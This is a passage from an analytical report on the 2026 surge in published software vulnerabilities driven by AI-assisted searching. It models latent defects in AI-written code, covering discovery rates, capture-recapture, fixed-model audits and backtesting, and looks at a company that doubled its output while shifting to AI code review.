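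Most of the year's growth in vulnerability counts came after April. In the monthly data from Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), the January to April total was 27% above the same months of 2025, while the May to November total was more than three times its 2025 level. The first four months accounted for only 7% of the increase through November.

Microsoft's figures are the clearest sign that searching has increased. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), a post from Cisco's security research group Talos, reports that Microsoft published about 100 vulnerabilities a month before June, 975 in September and 1,415 in October. The company numbers its own vulnerabilities, so GitHub's campaign doesn't explain the increase, and Microsoft's products are very unlikely to have become fourteen times as flawed in four months. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the overall rise to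 AI-assisted searching, KIberblick reports. Many organisations are doing the searching, since VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 of the year's CVEs, about 0.5%.

New code could explain the rise instead, but only if developers have been adding vulnerabilities much faster than before. If vulnerabilities take four years to find on average, as GitHub estimates, the steady-state stock is the monthly number of discoveries multiplied by that delay. 2025's average of about 4,000 records a month then implies 191,000 latent vulnerabilities, and November's 17,223 records would imply 827,000. To reach that stock in 11 months while people were finding 106,000, developers would have had to add about 67,000 a month, 17 times the old rate. That isn't impossible, since commits on GitHub have risen about fourteenfold. But about four fifths of November's discoveries would then be in code written in 2026,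 which anyone could check by tracing a sample of them to the commits that introduced them.

The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit may help show whether the new finds matter, but sources disagree on whether that share has held steady. VulnCheck puts it at a stable 1.4%, which would mean that the number exploited has doubled along with the total. Other counts of exploited vulnerabilities have grown more slowly. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities grew 37% faster than a year earlier, while published vulnerabilities rose 105%. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two thirds in the monthly average.

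Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not divide exploited vulnerabilities by published ones, because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which inflates the published count. Attackers have also had little time to use the newest vulnerabilities. A stable ratio of 1.4% is therefore weak evidence that the new finds are as dangerous as the old ones.

### What forecasters expected

In February, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST, 2026) published the best-known forecast of the year's CVE total. Gamblin published a revised forecast in May.

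| | Total for 2026 |
|---|---|
| FIRST, central estimate (February) | 59,427 |
| FIRST, 90% interval (February) | 30,012 to 117,673 |
| Gamblin (May) | 65,632 |
| Epoch AI's count to 5 December | 109,348 |
| Full year at November's pace | about 124,000 |

At November's pace, the count will pass the top of FIRST's interval around 20 December. The interval is wide, running from half the central estimate to double it. If FIRST's uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, which fits those limits, its forecast implied about a 4% chance of a total of 124,000 or more.

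FIRST's model used past CVE records and allowed for a change in publication patterns in 2017–18. FIRST names no data source that measures how hard people search or how well AI models find flaws. That omission mattered little in 2025, when the yearly forecast was off by about 7.5%, or in early 2026. The records from January to April 2026, multiplied by three, come to about 61,000, very close to FIRST's central estimate. Gamblin reported that the same months were 46% above forecast, but he used a lower monthly forecast series that adds up to 43,757.

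Gamblin's forecast used exponential smoothing, which gives recent months the most weight. It predicted 5,593 records for November, less than a third of the actual number, and the year's count passed his full-year forecast in September. He had argued that the rise was not a "vulnerability explosion" and that GitHub's growth should level off once it finished numbering old advisories. That was a reasonable reading of the first four months. He also expected AI-assisted auditing to become significant in the second half of the year, but his model could not account for it.

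FIRST's central estimate for 2027 is 51,018 vulnerabilities, less than half the number already recorded in 2026. A forecaster updating it will also have to allow for new disclosure rules. For vulnerabilities it reports from 1 January 2027 onward, Anthropic will publish serious ones after 30 days and others after 45 days, instead of waiting 90 days (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026).

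Suppose a company reports 1,000 vulnerabilities every month and each becomes public at its disclosure deadline. If the deadline falls from three months to one for reports made from January onward, the November and January reports both become public in February, and the December and February reports both become public in March. The number published doubles in those two months, although nobody has introduced or found more vulnerabilities than usual.

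### Found but not fixed

A vulnerability stops being latent when somebody finds it, but it can still do harm until maintainers fix it and users install the fix. When finding outpaces fixing, a forecast needs a separate count:

known but unfixed = found so far − fixed so far

Anthropic's public ledger shows how hard this is to measure. In April 2026, the company launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners its Mythos model to search for vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and lists its reports in the ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives this breakdown for 2 November, from an analysis by VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity:

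| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes alongside the ledger counts 629 vulnerabilities with a released fix, or 12% of those Anthropic reported to maintainers. The figures above give only 4%, which is too low, because they count just 217 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that these are only the ones among the 629 that the ledger marks as fixed. It adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its critical analysis by advertising its own products.

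Many of the reports are also recent. The ledger grew from 2,736 entries in late August to 7,349 in early November, so 63% of the entries had been there for less than ten weeks. This is right truncation again, here in the delay between report and repair. Truncation doesn't fully explain the lack of repairs, though. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that only 15 more entries were marked "fixed" in those weeks, although the older reports had been waiting much longer.

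Some of the 4,866 aren't vulnerabilities. Poireault describes them as validated, but Anthropic's dashboard shows that 3,225 of its 5,087 reports went to maintainers without an independent check. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 25 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and the other six were of low severity.

These figures suggest that roughly 2,000 to 4,300 of the real vulnerabilities Anthropic has reported remain unfixed. Outside security firms confirmed 1,862 vulnerabilities before Anthropic reported them. If the other 3,225 reports are as unreliable as those to curl, about 770 of them are real. If they are as reliable as the findings the outside firms checked, 94% of which were valid, about 3,030 are real. Adding the 1,862 confirmed vulnerabilities to each estimate and subtracting the 629 fixes gives the range.

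The ledger also doesn't represent software in general, because it leaves out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). KIberblick, which runs a small AI-assisted search, says that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings, and attributes this to checking each report before sending it.

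The dashboard gives better evidence about the bottleneck. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) compares it with a version from 26 August. In the 68 days between them, outside firms reviewed 1,368 more findings, about 20 a day, while Anthropic's models produced nearly 12,000 more candidates, about 174 a day. At 20 a day, reviewing the remaining 31,590 candidates would take more than four years. Confirmed findings rose by 1,433, more than the number reviewed, so Anthropic or the firms must have changed some earlier verdicts. Better findings alone therefore don't explain the rise in the confirmed share from 91.4% to 94.2%.

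A vulnerability can become more dangerous after somebody finds it. Greig reports that Google attributes the rise in exploitation mainly to attackers who quickly turn published vulnerabilities into working attacks. AI tools may help them by comparing a program before and after a fix to identify the flaw. Forecasts of harm therefore need to account for how long users take to install fixes, as well as the number of latent vulnerabilities.

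### Does searching use up the supply?

The slow decline in OpenBSD didn't settle Rescorla's question of whether finding vulnerabilities noticeably reduces the number left. The 2026 surge is a much larger test because many organisations are searching the same old code at once.

Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through existing code, according to Hinton. Anthropic's experience gives this view some support. The company is shortening its deadlines partly because other people increasingly find the same vulnerabilities before they become public. Capture-recapture would predict such frequent rediscovery if the pool of vulnerabilities were limited. Frequent rediscovery also makes each fix more likely to remove a vulnerability that an attacker would have found.

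Excluding withdrawn entries, 1,654 of the ledger's 6,930 entries (24%) are duplicates. If each duplicate is a vulnerability that an outsider reported first, outsiders had already found roughly a quarter of the vulnerabilities that Claude finds. But some duplicates may be vulnerabilities that Anthropic's own models reported twice. Garrity sees a rise in duplicates, because he counts only two in the previous version of the ledger. EconoTimes notes that the earlier version labeled such entries "merged", so the two numbers aren't comparable. The overlap could also be misleadingly large if Claude and outsiders tend to miss the same vulnerabilities.

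Curl's experience also suggests depletion. In May, its maintainer spent hours checking five supposedly confirmed vulnerabilities from Mythos, and only one was real, with low severity. The later batch of 25 also contained no serious ones. But reports keep coming, and since 26 October curl has accepted those of low and medium severity only in public, because of an "avalanche", as quoted by KIberblick.

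In Firefox, however, one Anthropic model found 22 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in version 148, and a newer model found 271 that Mozilla fixed in version 150, according to Gamblin. If the first search had nearly exhausted the supply, the second should have found few. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) also reports that language models went from finding under 20% of the vulnerabilities in the CyberGym benchmark at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

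A fall in the Linux kernel's CVE count could mean fewer defects or just a stricter policy on which bugs get CVE numbers. The kernel's developers began issuing their own numbers in 2024 and give them to bugs that may not be vulnerabilities, on the grounds that any bug might be one. jericho.blog (2026) ranks them as the third-largest issuer of 2025.

These cases are compatible if each tool can find only a limited set of vulnerabilities. Repeated searches with one model turn up fewer and fewer new ones, and then a better model finds some that the earlier model could not. Whether vulnerabilities eventually run out depends on how many more each new model can find.

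Growth in the monthly counts slowed from 22% in September to 14% in October and 1% in November. The slowdown could be due to a dwindling supply of undiscovered bugs or a shortage of people to check reports, and the counts aren't yet enough to tell which. The daily average in the first days of December was already higher than November's.

Better data would record when each vulnerability entered the code, which tool found it, how much searching that took, and whether anyone else found it independently. If searching is depleting the undiscovered vulnerabilities, the same tool with the same effort should find fewer on each pass over code whose known vulnerabilities have been fixed. Independent searchers should also find the same vulnerabilities more often over time. CVE records don't contain enough information to check either prediction, and their dates show when a vulnerability was published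 rather than when it was discovered.

### Adjusting for effort

Musa's idea of measuring time by effort also applies to audits. Suppose AI agents search an unchanging program for 1,000 hours in one quarter and find 60 vulnerabilities, then search for 4,000 hours in the next quarter and find 120 more. Discoveries per quarter have doubled, so the Goel–Okumoto model gives no finite total when fitted to quarters. But discoveries per 100 hours have fallen from 6 to 3, and fitting the same model to hours gives an estimate of 232 vulnerabilities in total, of which 52 are still undiscovered.

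That estimate assumes that an hour of searching is equally productive in both quarters. If the team switched to a model that finds vulnerabilities twice as fast, the second quarter's searching was equivalent to 8,000 hours with the old model. The estimated number remaining then falls from 52 to fewer than 6. This correction still assumes that the new model is only faster, but it may also find vulnerabilities that the old one never would.

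Spending is easier to add up across human reviewers, fuzzers and AI agents, but prices change. If the price of running a model halves, discoveries per dollar double even if the code and the model stay the same. A forecaster should also count confirmed vulnerabilities rather than raw findings, and include the cost of confirming them.

Keeping one tool fixed as a reference is more reliable. The team repeats the audit at regular intervals with the same model, instructions and budget. The model must remain available, such as one whose weights the team can download. When a better model arrives, the team runs both models on the old code and on the code it has merged since.

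Suppose model A audits 100,000 lines in January and finds 100 vulnerabilities, which the team fixes. By July, the team has merged another 50,000 lines, and model B is available. Each model audits all the code separately, before the team fixes anything further:

| July audit | January's code | Code merged since |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 60 |
| Model B, including everything A found | 80 | 110 |

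A team that simply switched to model B would see discoveries rise from 100 to 190 and might blame the new code. The table separates the causes:

- **Depletion:** Model A found 100 vulnerabilities in the old code in January and only 10 in July, so it has nearly exhausted what it can find there.
- **Injection:** Model A found 1.0 vulnerability per 1,000 lines on its first pass over the old code and 1.2 in the new code. The new code therefore seems about 20% worse per line.
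- **A better tool:** Model B brought the number known in January's code from 100 to 180, so the first audit had missed at least 44% of them.

The last comparison gives a correction factor of 1.8 for estimates based on model A's first audit. If successive models give factors of 1.8, 1.3 and 1.05, the known total is levelling off, at least for the kinds of vulnerability that AI models can find. If each new model gives another 1.8, many vulnerabilities remain in the old code. The Firefox figures would give a factor of about 13 (293/22), but the second search may have been much larger, in addition to using a better model.

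The injection estimate depends on model A being equally good at finding vulnerabilities in both sets of code, which is doubtful if it also wrote the new code. The team can check by planting the same kinds of defect in both.

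## Can the methods be combined into one forecast?

Repeated audits with a fixed model can separate injection from discovery at one moment, but a forecast also has to work out how the two add up over time. Let *H* be the hidden stock, *V* the number of lines merged per year, *r* the injection rate and *h* the discovery rate. The hidden stock then changes at the rate:

dH/dt = rV − hH

Suppose a team merges 1 million lines a year with one latent defect per 1,000 lines, which adds 1,000 latent defects a year. If *h* is 0.35 a year, each defect has about a 30% chance of discovery within a year, and the average time to discovery is 34 months. The stock of undiscovered defects, *H*, grows until defects are discovered as fast as they are introduced. Then hH = rV, so *H* levels off at 1,000/0.35, or about 2,900.

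*2020 State of the Octoverse* argues that if developers introduce vulnerabilities at a constant rate, the rate of discovery must lag well behind. Its typical delay of 218 weeks gives an *h* of 0.24 a year. In this model the lag is temporary, because annual discoveries reach 63% of annual introductions after about four years and 95% after about twelve. Eventually, as many vulnerabilities are discovered each year as are introduced, though each still typically goes undiscovered for about four years. The gap between the two rates lasts only if the volume of new code keeps growing.

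### Growing code stays mostly unexplored

Suppose *V* grows at a continuous rate *g*. Volume doubles every year when *g* is 0.69. After some years the hidden stock grows at the same rate as the code, so dH/dt = gH, and the hidden share follows in three steps:

1. Substituting gH into the equation gives gH = rV − hH, so H = rV/(g + h).
2. The total number of defects ever introduced also grows at rate *g*, but nothing is subtracted from it. So g × total = rV, and the total is rV/g.
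3. Dividing the stock by the total gives:

hidden share = g/(g + h)

If volume doubles every year and *h* is 0.35, the hidden share is 0.69/1.04, or about 66%. The number of defects found in a year is h/(g + h), or about 34%, of the number introduced that year. If a company introduces 1,000 latent defects this year, it introduced 500 last year, 250 the year before, and about 2,000 in all. About 1,330 of them are still hidden, and people find about 340 this year.

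Neither *r* nor *V* appears in the formula. Worse code has more hidden defects, but the hidden share stays the same.

In a young code base, the share of defects that are hidden starts above its long-run level. If the team began from nothing, the share is 86% after one year, 78% after two and 68% after five. With constant volume, it would keep falling, to 47% after five years and 28% after ten.

AI-written code has recently grown much faster than this. In Liu and colleagues' data, AI tools signed 56,955 commits that were six to nine months old and 147,979 that were under three months old. These counts imply a *g* of about 1.9 a year, or a doubling every four to five months. With that *g* and an *h* of 0.35, about 84% of the defects would be hidden.

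### Why new AI code looks better than it is

Suppose people have merged human code at a constant rate for ten years, and AI-written code has doubled in volume each year for two years. Both have one latent defect per 1,000 lines and an *h* of 0.35. People have found 72% of the defects in the human code and 22% of those in the AI-written code, so the human code has 3.2 times as many known defects per line. Even if the AI-written code had twice as many defects per line, it would still look better, with 0.45 known defects per 1,000 lines compared with 0.72 for the human code.

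While growth continues, waiting does little to correct this bias, because at no point have people found more than 34% of the defects in the AI-written code. A fair comparison counts only defects found within a fixed time after merging, such as 12 months, and only in code at least that old.

Because of right truncation, growth also makes the observed delays too short. Among the defects found so far, the average delay is 1/(g + h), which is 11.5 months in the example with yearly doubling. The true average is 34 months. A forecaster who took 11.5 months at face value would put *h* at 1.04 and the hidden share at 40% instead of 66%. Because *g* can be read from the version history, there is a simple correction:

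h = 1/(average delay of found defects) − g

It works only if the code has grown steadily for several years and every defect is equally easy to find.

### Repairs and harder defects

Some repairs add new defects. If each repair adds *f* new latent defects on average, the equation becomes:

dH/dt = rV − (1 − f)hH

With yearly doubling and an *h* of 0.35, the hidden stock is 7% larger if one in five repairs adds a defect, and 20% larger if half of them do. The effect is small because most of the stock comes from new code.

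There is no good measurement of *f*. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, reports that OpenAI's Defense Factory had to roll back 0.53% of the security fixes it wrote and checked for partner organisations. This figure probably underestimates *f*, because a fix is rolled back only if somebody notices the problem. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 170 cases in which AI agents' code passed its checks but was not secure. In 52 of them (31%), the agent had introduced a vulnerability that the original code did not have. The 31% can't be used as *f* because it is a share of failures, and *f* is a share of all repairs.

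Liu and colleagues found that AI-written commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security warnings as they removed. Those commits include new features as well as repairs, so this ratio can't serve as *f* either.

Differences between defects matter more. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) measured the lifetimes of faults in two public bug collections. Developers fixed many within a day or a week, but most of the rest lasted months or years. An exponential curve underestimated the number of very long lifetimes. The warnings Liu and colleagues studied, which survived at about the same rate regardless of age, don't fit a single *h* either.

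*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) found that AI agents, too, notice some kinds of defects more often than others. Eleven models anticipated 18.3% of the easy defects that surfaced later in their tasks, but only 2.1% of the hard ones. They also did worse on defects that silently give a wrong answer (12.5%) than on those that raise an error (18.5%).

The model can handle this by giving each class of defect its own equation. The hidden share is then an average over the classes, weighted by how many defects of each class developers introduce:

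hidden share = sum of (share of introductions × g/(g + h)) over the classes

In the earlier mixture, half the defects are easy, taking 2 months to find on average, and half are hard, taking 58. If volume doubles yearly, 10% of the easy defects and 77% of the hard ones are hidden, or 44% overall. Hard defects make up nearly 90% of the hidden ones.

A forecaster who assumed a single rate would underestimate the hidden share here. The found defects are mostly easy ones, with an average delay of about four months. Even after the correction for growth, that delay gives an *h* of 2.2 and a hidden share of 24%, little more than half the true figure.

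### Different defect rates, same discoveries

In young code, people have found so few defects that the stock is roughly everything introduced so far. At constant volume that is rVt after *t* years, so discoveries arrive at a rate of about h × rVt. Adding them up from the start gives:

discoveries so far ≈ rVh × t²/2

The early record depends only on the product of *r* and *h*, so bad code that people rarely search can produce the same record as good code that they search thoroughly.

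The table compares two teams that each merge 1 million lines a year. Team A's code has 2 latent defects per 1,000 lines and an *h* of 0.1. Team B's code has 0.5 per 1,000 lines and an *h* of 0.4.

| Time since start | Found, team A | Found, team B | Hidden, team A | Hidden, team B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25 | 23 | 975 | 227 |
| 1 year | 97 | 88 | 1,903 | 412 |
| 2 years | 375 | 312 | 3,625 | 688 |
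| 3 years | 816 | 626 | 5,184 | 874 |

After a year, the numbers of defects the two teams have found differ by about as much as chance alone would produce, but team A has more than four times as many hidden defects as team B. In the second year, A finds 2.9 times as many defects as in its first year, and B finds 2.5 times as many. With counts this small, chance shifts each ratio by about 0.3, so even two years of data are barely enough to tell the teams apart.

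Once a code base has been doubling yearly for long enough, its discoveries also double yearly, whatever *r* and *h* are. Code with 2 defects per 1,000 lines and an *h* of 0.1 then produces the same number of discoveries at every date as code with 0.69 defects per 1,000 lines and an *h* of 0.4, so more years of counts would not distinguish the two.

*Using Bayesian Networks to Predict Software Defects and Reliability*, by Fenton, Neil and Marquez, describes an extreme case. A company looked for its best projects by picking those with the fewest customer-reported defects per line, including some with none in their first six months. Almost all of them were so bad that customers had never used them. The discovery rate was therefore zero, and the counts gave no information about the code.

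A cautious response to such ambiguity is to report the worst case that fits the evidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* defends this approach against the charge that it is too pessimistic, arguing that a poor result shows how little the assessor's beliefs and observations can rule out. Here, however, there is no worst case to report, because a smaller *h* always allows more hidden defects. Someone has to set a minimum for *h* from other evidence.

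Old code can provide some. Nobody is adding defects to code finished ten years ago, so *r* drops out. *SoK* reports that, in software where the bugs' ages are known, severe bugs at least ten years old surfaced 6 to 11 times as often in 2026 as in 2025. The increase must come from more searching or more reporting, since those bugs were already there.

The size of the jump also sets an upper limit on how fast people were finding such bugs before. If they had found a quarter of them in 2025, only three times as many would have been left. A sixfold rise that lasts a year means that people found at most one in seven in 2025, which puts the old *h* below about 0.15 a year. An elevenfold rise means they found at most one in twelve, which puts it below about 0.09. The calculation ignores bugs that turned ten years old in the meantime, and a change in reporting would weaken it.

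### What each method can supply

*V* is the easiest quantity to measure if the team can tell which code AI wrote, because the version history records it. Field studies provide the ratio of AI to human injection rates. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) counted 10.04 static-analysis alerts per 1,000 lines of AI-written code and 13.56 in matched human code, a ratio of 0.74. For high-risk alerts the ratio was 0.99, and in C the AI-written code did worse. These results fit the earlier central estimate of about one.

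To turn a ratio into a forecast, a team has to multiply it by an absolute defect rate. Capture-recapture can provide that rate if reviewers inspect a random sample of merged changes. Suppose two reviewers inspect the same 10,000 lines and the overlap in their findings implies 40 defects. The rate is then 4 per 1,000 lines, which the team can apply to all the code it merges. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) analyses the use of capture-recapture to estimate a rate rather than the total in one program. The estimated rate would still be too low if the reviewers tended to miss the same defects.

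Seeded defects help estimate *h*, but the share found in one search must be converted to a chance per year. If an audit finds 20% of the planted defects and the team runs two independent audits a year, *h* from audits is 0.45. If the same model runs both, the second audit mostly repeats the first, and the team finds little more than 20% all year.

The team can replant defects from its own history, but it rarely has many. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) used 40 changes that had introduced known vulnerabilities at one organisation. With 40 cases, if the measured detection rate is 50%, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 35% to 65%. Bug bounties, hired attackers and the organisation's engineers had found these vulnerabilities. Each source tends to find certain kinds, so the measured rate may not hold for the kinds that all three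 miss.

An audit also reduces the number of latent defects only if the ones it finds are fixed. According to *SoK*, maintainers fixed 5–26% of the vulnerabilities that outside programmes reported to them in bulk, compared with 58–94% of those in curated reports. If an audit finds 20% of the latent defects and maintainers fix a quarter of those, the total falls by 5%.

Growth curves can test whether one *h* is enough. In *PROBE*, the exponential curve, which has a single rate, underpredicted the later fixes most, as expected if some defects are much harder to find than others.

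*Transparent Combination of Expert and Measurement Data for Defect Prediction* (2014) points out that growth models and capture-recapture both use data from the testing or inspection they describe, so neither can help a manager plan that work beforehand. A forecast for next year has to take its inputs from past projects or expert judgement.

### Published combinations

Researchers have joined some of these methods before. Bloomfield and Guerra (2002), in *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments*, treated software development as a series of barriers. Each stage creates defects, and each later review or test catches some of them:

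residual defects = sum over stages of (defects created × share that every later barrier misses)

The model was tried on two projects at a company that builds safety-critical systems. For the first project, seven versions of the model gave estimates ranging from 0.95 to 2.69 residual defects per 1,000 lines. The versions that used the project's own detection rates gave the higher estimates, because its reviews caught far fewer defects than published industry data suggested. For the second project, a model based on the first project gave a 50% chance of 2 to 7 residual defects, and users found 5. That result is encouraging, but a single project can't show whether the intervals are reliable.

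Bloomfield and Guerra also found that changing the efficiency of reviews and tests hardly altered the total number of defects caught, but greatly altered how many escaped. For example, if 100 defects go through three successive reviews or tests, and each catches 80% of the defects that reach it, the team finds 99.2 and 0.8 escape. If each catches 60%, the team finds 93.6 and 6.4 escape. The team finds 6% fewer defects, but eight times as many escape, so a team that tracks only the defects it finds would probably miss the change.

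The estimated number of residual defects, *N*, then goes into the worst-case limit *N*/(e × t) on the failure rate. Bishop and Bloomfield show that when *N* is uncertain, it is conservative to use its average in their formula for the chance of running without failure. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they derive a tighter limit for defects whose failure rates follow a lognormal distribution, as earlier research suggested they do. Pai points out that the limit is invalid once people have found more than *N* defects.

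Bayesian networks allow for uncertainty in all the inputs at once. *Predicting software defects in varying development lifecycles using Bayesian nets* (Fenton, Neil and colleagues, 2006) starts with probability distributions for the number of defects introduced, the chance of finding each one and the chance of fixing it, and updates them all with new evidence. The defects left after one phase carry over to the next, so if each phase were a month of merges, the network would be a month-by-month version of dH/dt = rV − hH.

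Such a network can show which of the two explanations of a low count is more likely. In the simple network by Fenton, Neil and Marquez, if testers found no defects in a complex module, the testing was most likely poor. If the user then enters that the testing was very good, the module is probably free of defects.

The network still has the identification problem, because its estimate depends on the starting distributions. One organisation's data implied an average of 15 defects introduced per 1,000 lines. For 100,000 lines with 250 defects found, the network estimates that 1,250 remain, which is the 1,500 implied by the average minus the 250 found. For 5,000 lines with 100 defects found, it estimates that only 3 remain, because the 100 found already exceed the 75 implied by the average. A forecaster might reasonably conclude instead that the code is unusually bad and many more defects remain.

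*Estimating Software Reliability Using Size-biased Modelling* (Dey and Chakraborty, 2022) estimates a program's reliability and its total number of bugs together, and applies its model to two sets of testing data. None of these models covers AI-written code, and no published forecast appears to combine field studies of such code with growth curves and capture-recapture.

### An illustrative forecast

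In a hypothetical example, a company merges 1 million lines of AI-written code a year, and that volume has been growing steadily.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent defects per 1,000 lines of human code | 2.2 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| AI-written code relative to human code | 0.33 | 1 | 2 |
| Discovery rate *h*, per year | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Growth rate *g*, per year | 0.94 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

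The human rates come from *PROBE*. The low rate counts the defects that maintainers fixed within 18 months, and the others use the exponential curve's totals for five years and for all time. These rates describe existing code, from which people had already removed some defects, so new code may have more. The second row gives the earlier range of one third to twice the human rate.

The low value of *h* also comes from *PROBE*, whose exponential curve implies that maintainers fixed 19% of the defects in 18 months. The middle value comes from GitHub's figure of 218 weeks, and the high value from the 17-month average for JavaScript vulnerabilities. For *g*, the low value is the growth in AI's share of new code at Google, the middle value is the eightfold rise in merged code per engineer at Anthropic, and the high value is the growth in commits in Liu and colleagues' data.

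With every input at its middle value, the company has about 3,400 hidden defects, or 82% of those it has ever introduced, and finds about 820 a year. The next table shows the results of changing one input at a time.

| Input changed | Hidden stock, low value | Hidden stock, high value | Yearly discoveries, low value | Yearly discoveries, high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human defect rate | 1,600 | 8,700 | 390 | 2,100 |
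| AI relative to human | 1,100 | 6,900 | 270 | 1,600 |
| *h* | 3,700 | 2,500 | 520 | 1,800 |
| *g* | 3,900 | 2,100 | 940 | 520 |

The injection rate, which is the product of the first two inputs, accounts for most of the spread in the hidden stock. The discovery rate has little effect because the average line of code is only 11 months old, and most of its defects would still be hidden at any of the three rates. The stock would be about 21,500 defects if every input took its worst value and about 280 if every input took its best.

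That would change if the company stopped growing. At one million lines a year and the middle injection rate, the stock would eventually settle at 6,500 defects with the highest *h* and 33,000 with the lowest. How quickly people find defects therefore matters most for how long today's defects will last.

The company can narrow the range by counting the defects it discovers. Since it finds *hH* defects a year, the hidden stock *H* is the yearly count divided by *h*. If it finds 820, the stock is between 1,200 and 5,900. That is a fivefold range instead of a 76-fold one, and all of the remaining uncertainty comes from *h*.

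Field studies can't narrow this range further. At the middle growth rate, its two ends imply injection rates of 2.1 and 7.3 defects per 1,000 lines, both within the 0.7 to 23 that the first two inputs allow. Planting defects to measure *h* would therefore help this company more than another comparison of AI-written and human code. Even then, the estimate would cover only defects about as hard to find as the ones people already discover. The true stock could be far higher if many defects are much harder to find.

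### Testing a forecast on the past

A forecaster can test the combined model without waiting a year, by pretending that it is an earlier date:

1. Freeze the data, for instance on 1 December 2025, and discard everything that people learned later.
2. Estimate *r*, *V*, *h* and *g* from what remains, and predict how many defects people will find in the next 12 months. Give separate predictions for the frozen code and for code merged afterwards, each with a 90% interval.
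3. Count the actual discoveries, using the same rules for what is a defect and who wrote the code.
4. Repeat for many projects and score the intervals.

The second step needs an assumption about how hard people will search. A forecaster can make predictions for several levels of effort, then score the one for the level closest to the actual effort.

Later knowledge can leak into the first step, because an AI model that helps audit the frozen code may have been trained on the later fixes. *PROBE* tested for this by checking whether models were better at finding bugs that maintainers fixed earlier in the 18 months, and found no clear sign of it. The test could not rule out leakage for three models whose training data may include all of the fixes.

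A real forecast must also predict the total number of fixes, whereas the growth curves in *PROBE* started from the known total.

Scoring has to reward narrow intervals as well as correct ones, or a forecaster could score well by always predicting between zero and a million. A common score for 90% intervals is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the actual count falls outside the interval. Lower scores are better. If people find 120 defects, an interval of 50 to 150 scores 100, one of 90 to 110 scores 20 + 20 × 10 = 220, and one of 0 to 1,000 scores 1,000. The forecaster should also score a simple rule, such as assuming that discoveries grow as fast as they did last year, because a complicated model isn't worth the effort if it doesn't beat that rule.

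Twenty projects are too few to judge a forecaster's 90% intervals with confidence. Good intervals should contain the actual count in about 18 of the 20, but intervals that contain it only 80% of the time would still succeed in 18 or more about one time in five. The projects also share the same AI tools and the same changes in defect searching, so their errors are likely to be correlated.

A good score would show that the model predicts discoveries, but it wouldn't confirm the estimated number of hidden defects. Teams A and B would discover nearly the same number of defects in their first year, so forecasts based on either team's number of hidden defects would score about equally well. A large extra search at the end of the year could distinguish the two cases. If an audit finds 30% of planted defects, and real ones are as easy to find, it should find about 570 defects in team A's code and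 about 120 in team B's.

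## What does this imply for automating software and AI development?

A team like A or B can't tell from its first year's records whether it is safe to merge more code with less review, but companies are making that choice anyway. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

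### Twice the output, less human review

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-authored. The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the work.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (relative to early 2025) | 1 | 3.1 |
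| Developers acting as reviewers (relative to early 2025) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages don't show that the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number on which a human reviewer wrote something rose about 1.7-fold, so reviewers were doing more work than before. The number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, as their share of the total grew from 11% to 32%.

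Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. In the two weeks after merging AI-authored code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that such measures miss latent defects. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Without the company's bug tracker, nobody can tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old defects or new ones.

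An invented example shows how the shift in review could affect the injection rate. Suppose a human review with a written comment catches half the defects in a change, a silent approval catches none, and an AI review catches a third. Suppose also that each draft contains as many defects as before. The average pull request would then let about 15% fewer defects through, because the extra AI reviews would more than make up for the less thorough human ones. But with 3.1 times as many pull requests, the company would add about 2.6 times as many latent defects. The total would stay level only if AI reviews caught about 90% of the defects in a change.

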